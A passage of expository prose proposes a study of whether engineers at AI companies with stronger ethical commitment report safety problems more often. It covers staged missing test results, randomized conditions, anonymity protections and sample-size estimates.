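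A university team could begin by surveying engineers at several AI companies about their general values, what they would do in a specific case, whether they see reporting safety concerns as their job, and what they expect would happen to them if they reported one. The team would repeat the survey six months later to see whose answers were stable. It would publish its predictions and planned analysis before it knew about anyone's conduct.

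It is harder to identify the staff who witnessed a problem. Computer logs can show who opened a test record with a missing result, but a person's ethical commitment may affect whether they open the record and whether they notice the gap. The researchers could avoid this difficulty by staging a problem. After a real test was complete and its result safely stored elsewhere, they would remove the result from the copy that a participant had to review. Every participant would then see similar evidence of a similar problem, and no release would depend on what they did.

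Staging would also let the researchers randomly assign participants to different conditions. Some participants would see that their manager had already signed the summary, and others would not. Some would get a reminder of whom to call. The study could then compare the effect of these conditions with the difference between participants with high and low commitment scores.

Participants would have to agree in advance to the possibility of staged problems during the year. Knowing this would probably make them more alert and raise the reporting rate, so the study would be better at showing who reports problems than how many people normally do. It could also create a safety risk, because an engineer who finds a real gap might dismiss it as part of the study. The researchers would have to stage few problems, tell participants to treat every gap as real, and stop the study if anyone ignored a real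 gap because they thought it was staged.

To verify what participants did, the team would check messages to managers and senior staff, formal reports and changes to the test records. Two people who didn't know the participants' survey scores would classify each response, including indirect questions. The team would also follow up with participants who had left the company, so that the data included any dissenters among them.

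To protect anonymity, an outside organization would hold the only list linking names to code numbers. The company would send it records of conduct and get back only combined results for large groups, so no manager would learn who had missed or ignored a staged problem. A court might order the organization to hand over the list, so the organization should destroy it as soon as it has matched the records.

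The study would need about 440 witnesses to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 14% and 6% in the illustration. Using exact scores instead of splitting participants into two halves would reduce this to about 240. Researchers would again have to follow thousands of people to find that many witnesses to real problems. If they staged the problems instead, 440 participants would be enough, provided each faced a separate problem, because twenty engineers who discussed the same missing result would not be making 20 independent decisions.

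If the half with higher commitment scores escalated more often under the same conditions, a commitment survey would have some value in predicting who speaks up. If the scores made no difference but seeing reporting as part of one's job did, companies should change their survey questions. A study of this size would reveal little about who goes to a regulator or the press, because those acts are too rare and researchers could not ethically stage a danger serious enough to prompt them.
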